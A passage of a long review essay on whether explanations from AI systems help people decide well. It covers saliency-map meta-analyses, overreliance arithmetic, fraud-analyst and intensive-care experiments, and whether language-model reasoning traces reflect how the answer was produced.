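Haag suggests that performance depends on how well an explanation fits the task. For example, a counterfactual could help someone exploring how to change an outcome but may be of no use to someone sorting cases quickly. This is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not measure fit.

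The meta-analysis also cannot show whether explanations are worth the time and mental effort they take, because it covers accuracy but neither of those. The 6 seconds in the loan example came from another source. The comparison groups varied too, since some saw the AI's confidence as well as its answer.

### Saliency maps

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps. Of these, 47 compared showing users the maps with showing them no explanation, and some of the 47 reported several outcomes.

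| Outcome reported | Share of the 47 studies |
|---|---|
| Saliency maps helped | 55.3% |
| No effect | 70.2% |
| Saliency maps made performance worse | 29.8% |

These shares look more favourable than the pooled effect of 0.09, but a study that found one benefit in six comparisons counts towards the 55.3%, however small the benefit was. Only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis of performance, so some of the benefits and drawbacks may be due to chance.

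Müller separated tasks about the AI, such as predicting its output, from tasks about the image, such as deciding whether an X-ray shows a tumour. Explanations helped less often in tasks about the image, which are closer to what most end users do, and usually only when the AI was right. In tasks about the AI, they usually helped only when it was wrong. In the abstract of the version published in 2025, Müller states only that the AI's accuracy strongly affected the outcomes.

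If the maps made people more willing to accept the AI's answer, they would help only when the AI was right. The same would happen if they drew people's attention to the relevant part of the image when the AI was right and to the wrong part when it was wrong. In either case, the maps would give little protection against the AI's mistakes.

In the 68 studies Müller reviewed, the technical details of the maps had surprisingly little influence on the results. Only about 9% of the studies tested experts in the subject of the images, so Müller found too little evidence to say much about differences between people. Ten studies measured how long people took.

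### The same accuracy with more overreliance

An explanation can greatly change people's decisions even when a study finds no difference in accuracy. Suppose two groups of loan officers each decide 100 yes-or-no cases, and the AI is right in 80 of them.

| | Prediction only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 68 | 74 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 8 | 14 |
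| Wrong answers rejected | 12 | 6 |
| Correct decisions | 68 + 12 = 80 | 74 + 6 = 80 |
| Overreliance | 40% | 70% |

Both groups score 80%. The officers with explanations accept six more of the AI's right answers, and this exactly makes up for the six additional wrong answers they accept. In general, accuracy stays the same when

p × (rise in acceptance of right answers) = (1 − p) × (rise in acceptance of wrong answers),

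where p is the share of cases on which the AI is right. Here, 0.8 × 7.5 points = 0.2 × 30 points. Because right answers are four times as common as wrong ones, overreliance can rise by 30 points before accuracy suffers.

The two groups' results would differ if the AI became less accurate, for example because the economy changed. If it were right in only 60 cases out of 100 and the officers accepted its right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, the group with predictions only would make 75 correct decisions and the group with explanations 67.5. If the AI instead improved to 90 out of 100, the group with explanations would do better, with 86 correct decisions to 82.5. Explanations that make no difference to accuracy in one experiment could therefore still help or harm decisions when the AI's accuracy changes.

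It also matters who is affected by the mistakes. If most of the AI's 20 errors affected applicants with unusual work histories, the officers with explanations would catch fewer of these errors, even though their overall score was the same.

### What people did with explanations of wrong answers

Bansal and colleagues found something close to this pattern. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, and answering 20 logic questions from preparation material for a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw explanations: highlighted words for the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions.

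On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of that answer. Adding the explanation made no significant difference on beer reviews or in the other tasks. The beer task had about 100 people in each group, and individual scores varied little, so explanations are unlikely to have raised scores on it by more than about one percentage point.

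When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered participants' accuracy on beer reviews and logic questions but raised it by about 5% on book reviews. Most of the AI's mistakes on the book reviews were easy for people to spot unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants who had seen obvious mistakes learned to rely on the AI less.

The team tried several ways to reduce overreliance. Some participants saw arguments for the AI's top two choices. Others saw both arguments only when the AI's confidence was low. This adaptive version made people less likely to follow the AI when its confidence was low, but it didn't make their final decisions significantly more accurate. On a difficult logic question, people who doubt a wrong answer still have to find the right one.

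Explanations written by a person did not significantly improve accuracy either, though people liked them. On beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw adaptive explanations prepared by a person found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence.

One possible reason the logic explanations did not improve decisions is that participants saw a reasonable-looking argument even when the AI was wrong, which gave them little help in telling whether it was right. One of the researchers had condensed a book's explanations of the correct answers, then written supporting arguments for the wrong options in a similar tone and length.

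Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds that the AI is right, after reading = odds before reading × (chance of seeing such an explanation if the AI is right ÷ chance of seeing it if the AI is wrong).

If explanations look equally convincing for right and wrong answers, the ratio is 1 and a reader should be no more confident than before. Suppose instead that 90% of explanations for right answers look convincing, compared with 60% of those for wrong answers. If the AI is right 65% of the time, a convincing explanation should raise a reader's confidence only to 74%, while an unconvincing one should lower it to 32%. Such explanations are most useful when they look bad for a wrong answer, as the highlighted maze path did when it went through a wall.

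Language models can write a fluent argument for almost any answer. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich and colleagues (2026) tested how much these arguments affect people's decisions. They divided 320 people evenly between two tasks, predicting whether a student would pass a class and whether a person earned more than $108,000 a year. Within each task, one group saw only a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The other groups also saw a neutral explanation, a persuasive one, or an extremely persuasive one that the model wrote in a "propaganda and logical fallacies style". Each person made six practice decisions and then 20 more, and learned after each whether it was correct.

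The type of explanation had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.44), but it did affect how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03). People followed it significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone, but not with extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because they found these unconvincing. In an unplanned analysis, much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

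Participants in the study also took longer to respond to extremely persuasive explanations. This was the main difference in response times between the groups (p = 0.03), but individual times varied widely, so the size of the delay is uncertain.

The recorded times also exclude the time each explanation took to appear on the screen. With a 250-millisecond pause before about a quarter of the words, a 160-word explanation would take about 10 seconds to appear. Similar recorded times would therefore not mean that a neutral explanation added no time.

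Among people shown only the AI's prediction, 30% combined it with their own judgement well enough to be more accurate than the AI. The share was 31% with neutral explanations, 23% with persuasive ones and 24% with extremely persuasive ones. These differences were not statistically significant, but they don't suggest that persuasion helps.

### How the design of a study changes the answer

When an AI is much more accurate than the people using it, explanations can look useful because people become more accurate just by accepting more of its answers. Bansal and colleagues list earlier studies with this accuracy gap in which explanations seemed to help. In one, people trying to identify fake hotel reviews scored 51% alone and 75% with the AI. The AI scored 87% by itself, so the participants would have done better by accepting all its answers.

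In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked 102 people to judge from photographs whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on a plate of food. A simulated AI was right on 75% of the 24 plates. People were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its recommendations, and 74% with both recommendations and explanations. The 6-point gain favours explanations, but people would have scored 75% by accepting every recommendation.

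The evidence for the gain is also weaker than its p-value of 0.02 suggests. Only 19 people saw recommendations without explanations. The test appears to treat all 2,016 answers from the two groups as independent, although each person gave 24 of them and some people know more about food than others. But the team repeated the experiment with an almost identical design and got the same main results.

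Buçinca and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether easier ways of testing explanations give reliable results. These include proxy tasks, such as guessing the AI's answer, and asking people which explanation they prefer. The team compared explanations that showed four plates the AI had classed as similar with explanations that listed the main ingredients it had recognised. For the proxy task, they told 183 other people the true fat content and asked them to predict the AI's answer.

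| | Guessing the AI's answer (183 people) | Making the decision (65 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, out of 5 | Similar plates 3.55, ingredients 3.40 | Similar plates 3.44, ingredients 3.68 |
| Preferred explanation | Similar plates (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Overall accuracy | 64% with either | No significant difference |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Not comparable | Similar plates 63%, ingredients 48% |

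The preferred explanation changed with the task. People predicting the AI's answer preferred explanations that showed similar plates of food and found them less demanding. People making the decision themselves preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, although they caught more of the AI's mistakes with the similar plates. A team that asked these decision-makers which explanation they liked would have picked the one that led to more overreliance.

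Buçinca and colleagues think the tasks differ because people have to study the explanation to guess the AI's answer, but can ignore it when making a decision. A list of ingredients takes more thought to check, so people making decisions may have accepted the recommendation instead. This fits the cost-benefit account of why people skip explanations. A think-aloud version of the decision task also supports this account. Eight of its 11 participants preferred the similar plates, as people in the proxy task did, possibly because having to talk made them study the explanations.

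The experiment is stronger evidence against using ratings to measure performance than against using proxy tasks. People predicted the AI's answers equally well with both explanations in the proxy task, and their overall accuracy was also similar in the decision task. The proxy task missed the difference in how well people caught mistakes, but it didn't make the wrong explanation look better on performance.

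Haag's pooled effect of 0.09 excludes studies in which people guessed the model's answer. But in more than half of the saliency-map studies that Müller reviewed, the task focused on the AI rather than the image. Treating benefits in those studies as evidence of better diagnoses could be too optimistic.

### Whether people had a chance to learn

Supporters of explanations can object that most experiments end before people have learned to use the explanations. A loan officer who learned the outcomes of hundreds of cases might notice that the AI tends to be wrong when its explanatory chart shows most of the weight on a single missed payment. A study participant who judges 15 cases and never learns the right answers cannot discover this.

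In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) examined 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis of people working with AI. Participants typically attended one session with no practice and made a median of 30 decisions. Only ten studies had any conditions in which participants learned the correct answers during the main task, and only three of those examined how people's use of the AI changed over time.

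The team measured synergy, the standardized difference between how well people and AI performed together and how well the better of the two performed alone. A negative value means it would have been better to leave the decision to the better one alone.

| Studies with explanations | Synergy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback on outcomes | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With feedback on outcomes | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
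| Difference | 0.60 | 0 to 0.94 |

Synergy tended to be positive when people had both explanations and feedback, though the interval includes zero. In studies with explanations, Berger and colleagues estimate a 97% probability that feedback went with higher synergy. They found no evidence that feedback made a difference in studies without explanations. They conclude that explanations help people work well with an AI only if feedback lets them learn when the AI is reliable.

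The difference between the studies is large, but feedback may not have caused it. None of the 74 studies varied whether people received feedback, so the comparison is between experiments that also differed in their tasks, AIs and participants. Three of the seven tasks that combined feedback with explanations come from Bansal and colleagues, who had matched the AI's accuracy to people's. A person and an AI together can more easily outperform the better of the two when both are about equally accurate. When the AI is much more accurate, people usually make the combined result worse by overruling it.

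Positive synergy can also occur without any help from the explanations. When Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every case, people working with the AI did better than either alone, but they did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, had people predict whether offenders would reoffend, which is another of the seven tasks. The AI's predictions tended to help, and explanations gave no specific further benefit. The 2026 study of persuasive explanations, which is too recent to be among the 74, also gave feedback after every decision and found no gain in accuracy. The direct comparisons therefore give less support to combining explanations with feedback than the synergy figures do.

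Still, these experiments showed people few AI mistakes to learn from. An AI that is right on 84% of 50 reviews makes eight errors, and one that is right on 65% of 20 logic questions makes seven. If the errors have different causes, each kind may appear only once or twice. The results show that brief feedback is not enough, but they don't show what people could learn over months of use.

A better test would randomly assign people to four groups, with or without explanations and with or without feedback, and follow them for several weeks. The quantity of interest would be

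(accuracy with explanations − accuracy without, given feedback) − (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without, given no feedback).

A positive result would mean that feedback makes explanations more useful. Comparing only the groups that had explanations, with and without feedback, would not show this, because feedback could improve people's decisions even without explanations.

Even if such an experiment succeeded, many users could not get the same feedback at work. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The officer would see some of the AI's mistaken approvals but almost none of its mistaken refusals. A bank could partly make up for this by training officers on old loans with known outcomes, but these would also leave out refused applicants.

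## Explanations in fraud review and medicine

Most of the experiments so far tested members of the public on tasks outside their jobs. Professionals might benefit less from an explanation because they already know what to look for, or more because they can recognise a reason that makes no sense. Some of the more realistic tests involved fraud analysts and intensive-care doctors.

### Two experiments with the same fraud analysts

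A large online retailer uses a model to score each payment for its risk of fraud. The system approves payments with low scores and declines those with high ones, and analysts decide most of those in between. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on this work. Three professional analysts judged past payments from the range where the model was uncertain. For some payments they saw only the payment details and the customer's history. For others they also saw the model's score, either alone or with an explanation.

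Each explanation listed the six details that contributed most to the score, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it. The lists came from three feature attribution methods, SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter, but looked the same on the screen. LIME fits a simple model to the fraud model's outputs for slightly altered versions of a payment. TreeInterpreter follows a payment through the model's decision trees and records how each step changes the score.

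| What analysts saw | Payments | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments declined | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

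The score made analysts 15 seconds faster but 11 percentage points less accurate. Both differences were significant at the study's lenient threshold of p = 0.10. Adding explanations seemed to recover much of the lost accuracy, but neither accuracy nor time differed significantly from the score alone. The researchers chose the sample size to detect differences of 15 points, so they could easily have missed a smaller gain. Combined, the three explanation groups were about 7 points more accurate than the score-only group, with a rough 95% interval from just below zero to 15.

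These accuracy figures are hard to apply to the analysts' real work, because half of the payments in the test were frauds, compared with only 15% of the payments they normally review. In the test, analysts approved about three-quarters of the payments and so missed most of the frauds. If they had caught frauds and declined legitimate payments at the rates in the table, their accuracy on the normal mix of payments would have been 77% with the data alone, 72% with the score and 78% to 80% with explanations. The data-only condition would have dropped from first place to fourth. Approving every payment would have been 85% accurate, which is higher than any of the five conditions.

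### Counting the cost of each mistake

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same retailer, model and analysts in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022; final version 2024). They kept the real fraud rate of 15% and used 500 payments in each condition. Analysts could now escalate a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work. Two new placebo conditions showed explanations made of randomly chosen details, or of irrelevant ones such as the seconds in the payment time.

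The team also replaced accuracy with a measure of money lost. By its estimates, declining a legitimate payment costs the retailer 0.8 times the payment's value, because some customers abandon the purchase and a few never return. Approving a fraud costs 3 times its value, including fees and the risk of attracting more fraud. Each approved legitimate payment is worth 4 times its value once future purchases count. The measure is then

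share of revenue lost = (0.8 × legitimate payments declined + 3 × frauds approved) ÷ (4 × all legitimate payments),

with every payment counted at its dollar value.

Suppose 15 out of 100 payments of $100 each are frauds. A reviewer who approves them all is right 85% of the time but loses the retailer $4,500 out of a possible $34,000, or 13%. A reviewer who declines 10 legitimate payments and misses 8 frauds is right only 82% of the time but does a better job for the retailer, losing $3,200, or 9%.

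The next table shows the results. The mean times include a penalty of 600 seconds for each escalated payment, to represent the senior colleague's work. The last column leaves out that penalty to estimate the analysts' own time.

| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated | Mean time | Analysts' own time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 s | 44 s |
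| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 s | 38 s |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 s | 48 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 s | 49 s |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 s | 42 s |
| With random details | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 s | 49 s |
| With irrelevant details | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 s | 53 s |

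The score saved 28 seconds per payment, mostly because analysts escalated fewer payments. It also raised accuracy because analysts declined fewer legitimate payments, but they didn't catch more frauds, so the money lost barely fell. Amarasinghe and colleagues found that explanations did not significantly improve any measure of decision quality compared with the score. SHAP added a significant 16 seconds and TreeInterpreter a significant 14, while LIME added 6 seconds, which was not significant. About 10 seconds of the delay with SHAP and TreeInterpreter was the analysts' own time.

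Analysts felt surer with explanations even though their decisions were no better. They were certain of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. They also lost the most money with LIME. They were less confident with the random and irrelevant details, so they could tell these from sensible reasons, but the details didn't lead them to escalate more payments.

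The two experiments differed most in the effect of showing the score, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in 2021 and raised it by 6 in the repeat. Jesus and colleagues report that the 2021 gain from explanations was not statistically significant, although the 2024 paper describes it as significant. Neither experiment therefore found a significant gain in decision quality from adding explanations to the score. In the repeat, the apparent gain in accuracy disappeared, and explanations clearly slowed decisions.

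The team changed several things at once, so nobody can tell which change mattered most. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expected few frauds may have judged badly when half of the payments were fraudulent. Analysts also worked through the conditions in sequence, with SHAP as the first explanation and the placebos last, and the team thinks they may have learned to ignore the explanations by the end. The time estimates do not support this, since analysts spent at least as long on payments with placebos as on those with SHAP.

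The explanations seem to have affected the analysts' decisions. Analysts declined significantly fewer payments with SHAP and LIME than with the score alone. They caught about 39% of frauds with the three real explanations and 49% with the score, but each condition included only about 75 frauds, and the rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 23 points worse to 3 points better with explanations. The explanations may have reassured analysts about payments they should have stopped.

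In interviews afterwards, the analysts asked for explanations that showed how the highlighted details related to past decisions. They also suggested using the explanations to rearrange the screen to make important information easier to find. This could save time, whereas a separate list makes reviews take longer.

### Prescribing in intensive care

A fraud analyst's decision eventually turns out to be right or wrong, but many treatment decisions have no agreed right answer. For example, doctors treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, but experts do not know the best dose for each patient. An experiment can therefore measure how much an AI system's advice changes what doctors prescribe, but not whether it improves their prescriptions.

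In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe both treatments for 12 patients each, after four practice cases. Every doctor worked under four conditions, with different patients in each. They saw the patient's data alone or with one of three additions: the doses other doctors had given similar patients, the doses an AI system suggested, or those suggestions with a list of five important factors.

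Compared with prescriptions based on the data alone, the AI's suggestion shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour without an explanation and 85 ml an hour with one. The shift in the vasopressor dose was the same with or without the explanation. Seeing other doctors' doses had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. Doctors took 79 seconds per patient with the AI's suggestion alone and 83 seconds in each of the other three conditions, but this difference was not significant.

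The explanation did not make doctors follow the AI's advice more closely, and it did not noticeably slow them down. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the advice alone may already have persuaded everyone it was going to, or that doctors facing repeated, demanding decisions quickly formed a habit of using or ignoring the explanation. Doctors rated the explanations only about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and these ratings did not predict how closely they followed the advice.

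Several doctors commented that the listed factors did not seem physiologically plausible, perhaps partly because of how the system chose them. It sorts patients into 750 groups and suggests doses for each group. The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the group's average, which shows why the patient belongs to the group but not why the group should get that dose. A doctor who wants to know why a patient needs more fluid would expect to see something like low blood pressure, but the list might instead include an unremarkable temperature because it was typical of the group.

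When an AI finds patterns that doctors have missed, its explanations will sometimes include factors that seem implausible to doctors even though the AI is right. Doctors can't easily tell these factors from mistakes, which is a problem for designers.

### Where doctors looked when advice was unsafe

An explanation could protect a patient from bad AI advice if the doctor examined it and noticed that the reasoning was wrong. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues looked for signs of this in a simulated intensive-care ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse (*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, 2024). Nineteen doctors wore eye-tracking glasses while they assessed six patients with sepsis. For each patient, they chose doses, then saw an AI recommendation and could change the doses. Four of the six recommendations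 were safe, and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

Each recommendation appeared with four explanations, one in each corner of a large screen. They showed how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, the predicted change in the risk of death, the five most important factors, and three influential past cases from the training data. Doctors rated the past cases as the least useful, which is consistent with the oncologists' confusion over example patients.

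Doctors looked more at the AI screen when its advice was unsafe, but there was no clear sign that they turned to the explanations to check it. They averaged 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) on the screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe, a significant difference. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 for unsafe advice and 75 for safe advice. This difference was not significant, but the study was too small to rule out a real one.

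For each patient, doctors also saw the same explanations whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe, so nothing in the explanations could have revealed that the advice was unsafe. The experiment therefore could not show whether explanations that did reveal this would have helped.

Doctors blinked about 24 times a minute while looking at the AI screen and its explanations, compared with 12 times while looking at the patient, the monitor and the chart. People usually blink less when they concentrate, so the doctors may have been concentrating less on the AI's information. However, the chart had by far the lowest rate, which may only mean that doctors had to read it more carefully.

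Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, report the decisions of all 38 participants in the simulation, including those whose eye tracking failed. Doctors were asked whether they would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. They said yes for 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. The paper's headline figure of 92% for unsafe advice also counts doctors who asked for a senior opinion. Doctors caught most of the unsafe doses without looking noticeably more at the explanations or significantly more at the patient's chart or monitor. They had already settled on a dose of their own, so an extreme recommendation would have stood out. The result is weaker evidence about advice that is only slightly wrong.

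### Agreement with wrong predictions

Clinicians were much worse at rejecting wrong advice in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025). Ten hospital specialists, five in emergency medicine and five in infectious diseases, each reviewed ten past COVID-19 patients. An AI system predicted whether each patient needed a hospital bed or could go home. Clinicians saw three explanations of every prediction: SHAP scores, a small decision tree, and a diagram of how the model linked the patient's details.

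Clinicians agreed with the predictions in 86% of cases on average, although half of the predictions were wrong. Even if they accepted all 50 correct predictions, they also accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones, an overreliance rate of at least 72%. The three clinicians who were familiar with AI agreed less often, in 70% to 80% of cases.

The figure does not show how much the explanations contributed, because nobody saw predictions without them. The design may also have encouraged agreement, because each clinician saw five correct predictions before the five wrong ones and so had time to build up trust. "Wrong" meant that the prediction differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic. The two clinicians who thought aloud found many of these cases borderline, and agreeing with a wrong prediction in such a case is less serious than missing an obvious error.

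SHAP was the most popular explanation and the quickest to use. The two clinicians who thought aloud spent an average of 17 seconds on it, compared with over 30 on the decision tree, though talking probably lengthened both times. The emergency doctor liked the tree because it resembled the flow charts doctors use in emergencies. Emergency specialists chose SHAP 44% of the time and the tree 36%, while infectious-disease specialists chose SHAP 72% of the time. Bergomi and colleagues suggest that the extra effort of using the tree may encourage critical thinking, but they could not test this because they asked about agreement only after clinicians had seen all three explanations.

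Some medical evidence is more favourable. Nagendran and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which doctors reviewed chest X-rays with AI advice. Explanations improved accuracy among doctors who did not specialise in reading X-rays, but not among specialists. The title of Gaube and colleagues' paper attributes the benefit to correct advice, so the result does not show that explanations help doctors catch errors. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe a study in which five anaesthetists were better at spotting the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery when they had predictions with explanations, but the study did not test predictions without explanations.

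The X-ray result is a reason not to generalise from specialists to all clinicians. A junior doctor or a nurse might learn where to look from an explanation that a radiologist doesn't need. But someone with less expertise is also less able to recognise a bad explanation.

### Alerts with conflicting explanations

Different explanation methods can give different reasons for the same prediction. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) asked seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care how they would respond to this. The predictions came from a tool that warns staff up to eight hours before a patient is likely to deteriorate. For one patient, one method's main factor matched the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, but none of the other method's factors did. For another patient, both methods listed the right sign but ranked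 it differently.

The conflict did not worry participants much, as long as the alert was accurate. They would assess the patient either way, and one doctor said that different pieces of evidence often lead to the same conclusion. A list of factors matters less when staff use the alert only to decide whom to see first than when it recommends a drug. But three of the 14 participants warned that ambiguous factors could confuse people. Most participants trusted the tool more when its reasons matched their own thinking.

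Participants may have tolerated conflicting reasons partly because every alert in the scenarios was correct. On a ward, staff don't know whether an alert is correct when it appears, and conflicting reasons might make them doubt a good alert or waste time on a bad one. Rahman and colleagues also collected opinions about a prototype rather than observing people at work, and none of the participants had used an AI-based tool of this kind.

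Half of the participants wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional. They saw more need for them in complex cases, such as telling pneumonia from another lung disease, than in routine ones, such as allocating a bed. Several expected junior staff to benefit most. Participants preferred trends in breathing or blood pressure to facts that staff already know, such as the higher risk of long stays. Many also thought that repeated accurate alerts would build trust, so explanations might become less useful as people get to know the system.

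### Caseload, interruptions and responsibility

Spending 10 seconds on an explanation has different consequences in each of these jobs. In fraud review, the explanation could make up for the time it takes by preventing escalations. If each escalation takes 600 seconds, the explanation has to prevent one for every 60 payments. That would be plausible if analysts escalated 5.9% of payments, as they did with the data alone. With the score, they escalated only 2.2%, so the explanation would have to prevent three-quarters of the remaining escalations.

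Explanations would cover the cost of the time spent reading them much sooner if they helped analysts catch more frauds. Suppose an analyst earns $30 an hour, so 10 seconds spent reading an explanation cost about 8 cents, and the average payment is $100. By the retailer's estimates, each additional fraud caught saves $300, enough to cover explanations for 3,600 payments. About 540 of those payments would be frauds, so the share of frauds caught would have to rise by only 0.2 percentage points to cover the cost. The experiment had 75 frauds in each condition, too few to detect such a small gain, and analysts caught fewer frauds with explanations than without. Reading explanations for 3,600 payments would also take ten hours, which analysts with a fixed working day would have to take from reviewing other payments.

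In the Australian interviews about intensive care, one doctor said that an explanation that took a long time to read would distract from the patient. Half of the participants, however, thought that an explanation could help an overloaded clinician by sorting the information and prompting safety checks. The same explanation could do either, depending on whether it replaces a search through the chart or adds another screen to read. The simulated ward study by Festor and colleagues can't resolve this, because its doctors were under no time pressure and didn't face the competing priorities of a real unit. Frequent false alerts would add to the distraction, since each one would interrupt the clinician with an unnecessary explanation.

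Responsibility for errors changes which explanations are worth reading. Someone who only wants to be right as often as possible should decline a payment when it is more likely than not to be a fraud. By the retailer's estimates, it should decline whenever the expected loss from approving is greater:

3 × p > 0.8 × (1 − p),

where p is the probability of fraud. This is true whenever p is above 21%. An explanation that raises an analyst's estimate from 15% to 30% should therefore change the decision for the retailer, although it makes no difference to someone who counts all mistakes equally. An analyst who gets the blame for missed frauds but not for lost customers might decline at an even lower probability, or escalate the payment.

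Hospital doctors can share responsibility for a decision by asking a colleague. Junior doctors in the simulation asked for a second opinion 70% of the time, compared with 28% for senior doctors, and all doctors asked more often after unsafe advice than after safe advice. An explanation might make that conversation quicker by giving both people something specific to discuss, but it could also give the AI too much weight. A junior doctor in the Australian interviews expected such tools to become "bargaining chips" between clinical teams, because people trust written data more than a colleague's intuition. Even an explanation that did not improve a decision is useful to someone who may later have to defend it, because it records why they followed the AI.

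## Reasoning text shown by language models

The fraud analysts and most of the doctors saw lists of factors that showed little about how those factors led to the AI's output. A language model can write out a chain of reasoning in sentences, and many chatbots now show this text alongside the answer. The text can take much longer to read than a list of six factors, and a fluent chain of steps may make a wrong answer look right.

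### What people see, and what it describes

Some models, including DeepSeek R1, show users the full reasoning trace they generate before the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries of the trace. An after-the-fact justification is text a model writes to support an answer that already exists.

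Full reasoning traces can be too long to read. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a small model in the DeepSeek R1 family that generated an average of over 15,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per maths question. That is very roughly 11,000 words, which would take about 45 minutes to read at 240 words a minute.

None of these texts is guaranteed to describe how the model produced its answer. A full trace affects the answer, because the model generates the answer from the question and everything it has written so far, but the answer can also depend on things that aren't in the trace. Suppose a language model recommends refusing a loan, and its trace discusses only the applicant's income and missed payment. If changing only the applicant's postcode changes the recommendation to "approve", the postcode affected the recommendation even though it doesn't appear in the trace.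 A summary of the trace would omit the postcode too, and could introduce new errors.

A justification has the weakest connection to the process that produced the answer, because it is written afterward. Palod and colleagues had DeepSeek R1 answer the questions and DeepSeek V3 justify the answers. V3 had no access to R1's computation, so it could only write a plausible argument for each answer.

A reasoning trace can have sound steps and still lead to a wrong answer. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, trained models to answer questions in steps that a program could check. Correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of the test problems, and training on incorrect traces did not necessarily make the answers worse.

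How much it matters whether reasoning text shows how the model reached its answer depends on why someone is reading it. In a maths problem, a valid series of steps proves the answer however the model reached it. A loan officer can check that an applicant missed a payment, but this does not prove that refusal is right or that the postcode played no part. Most of the experiments on reasoning text use problems with answers that people can check, where the text is most likely to be useful.

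### Logic problems with and without a trace

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, report a preregistered experiment, meaning that they recorded their predictions and plans in advance. The analysis covers 559 people in the United States, who each solved ten logic problems in the style of the American law school admission test with a chatbot's help. One group saw only the chatbot's answers. Another saw a short summary of the reasoning with each answer. The third saw the full reasoning trace first and had to press a button to see the answer. The researchers hoped this would encourage people to think for themselves.

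Every participant had to consult the chatbot at least once per problem and could ask as many further questions as they liked. The researchers chose problems on which the chatbot was right only half the time.

| Average result | Answer only (187 people) | Full trace (183) | Summary (189) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| People's own estimate of problems solved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
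| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0 to 100) | 43.9 | 45.2 | 45.6 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| How interesting and exciting the chatbot was (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| Length of session | 43 min | 51 min | 59 min |

People shown full reasoning traces solved significantly fewer problems than people shown summaries or only answers. Summaries made no significant difference compared with answers alone, and the rough 95% interval for their effect runs from 0.4 fewer problems solved to 0.2 more. The team had predicted that both traces and summaries would improve performance.

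A person who accepted all of the chatbot's answers would have solved five problems. In general,

problems solved = 5 + wrong answers corrected − right answers abandoned.

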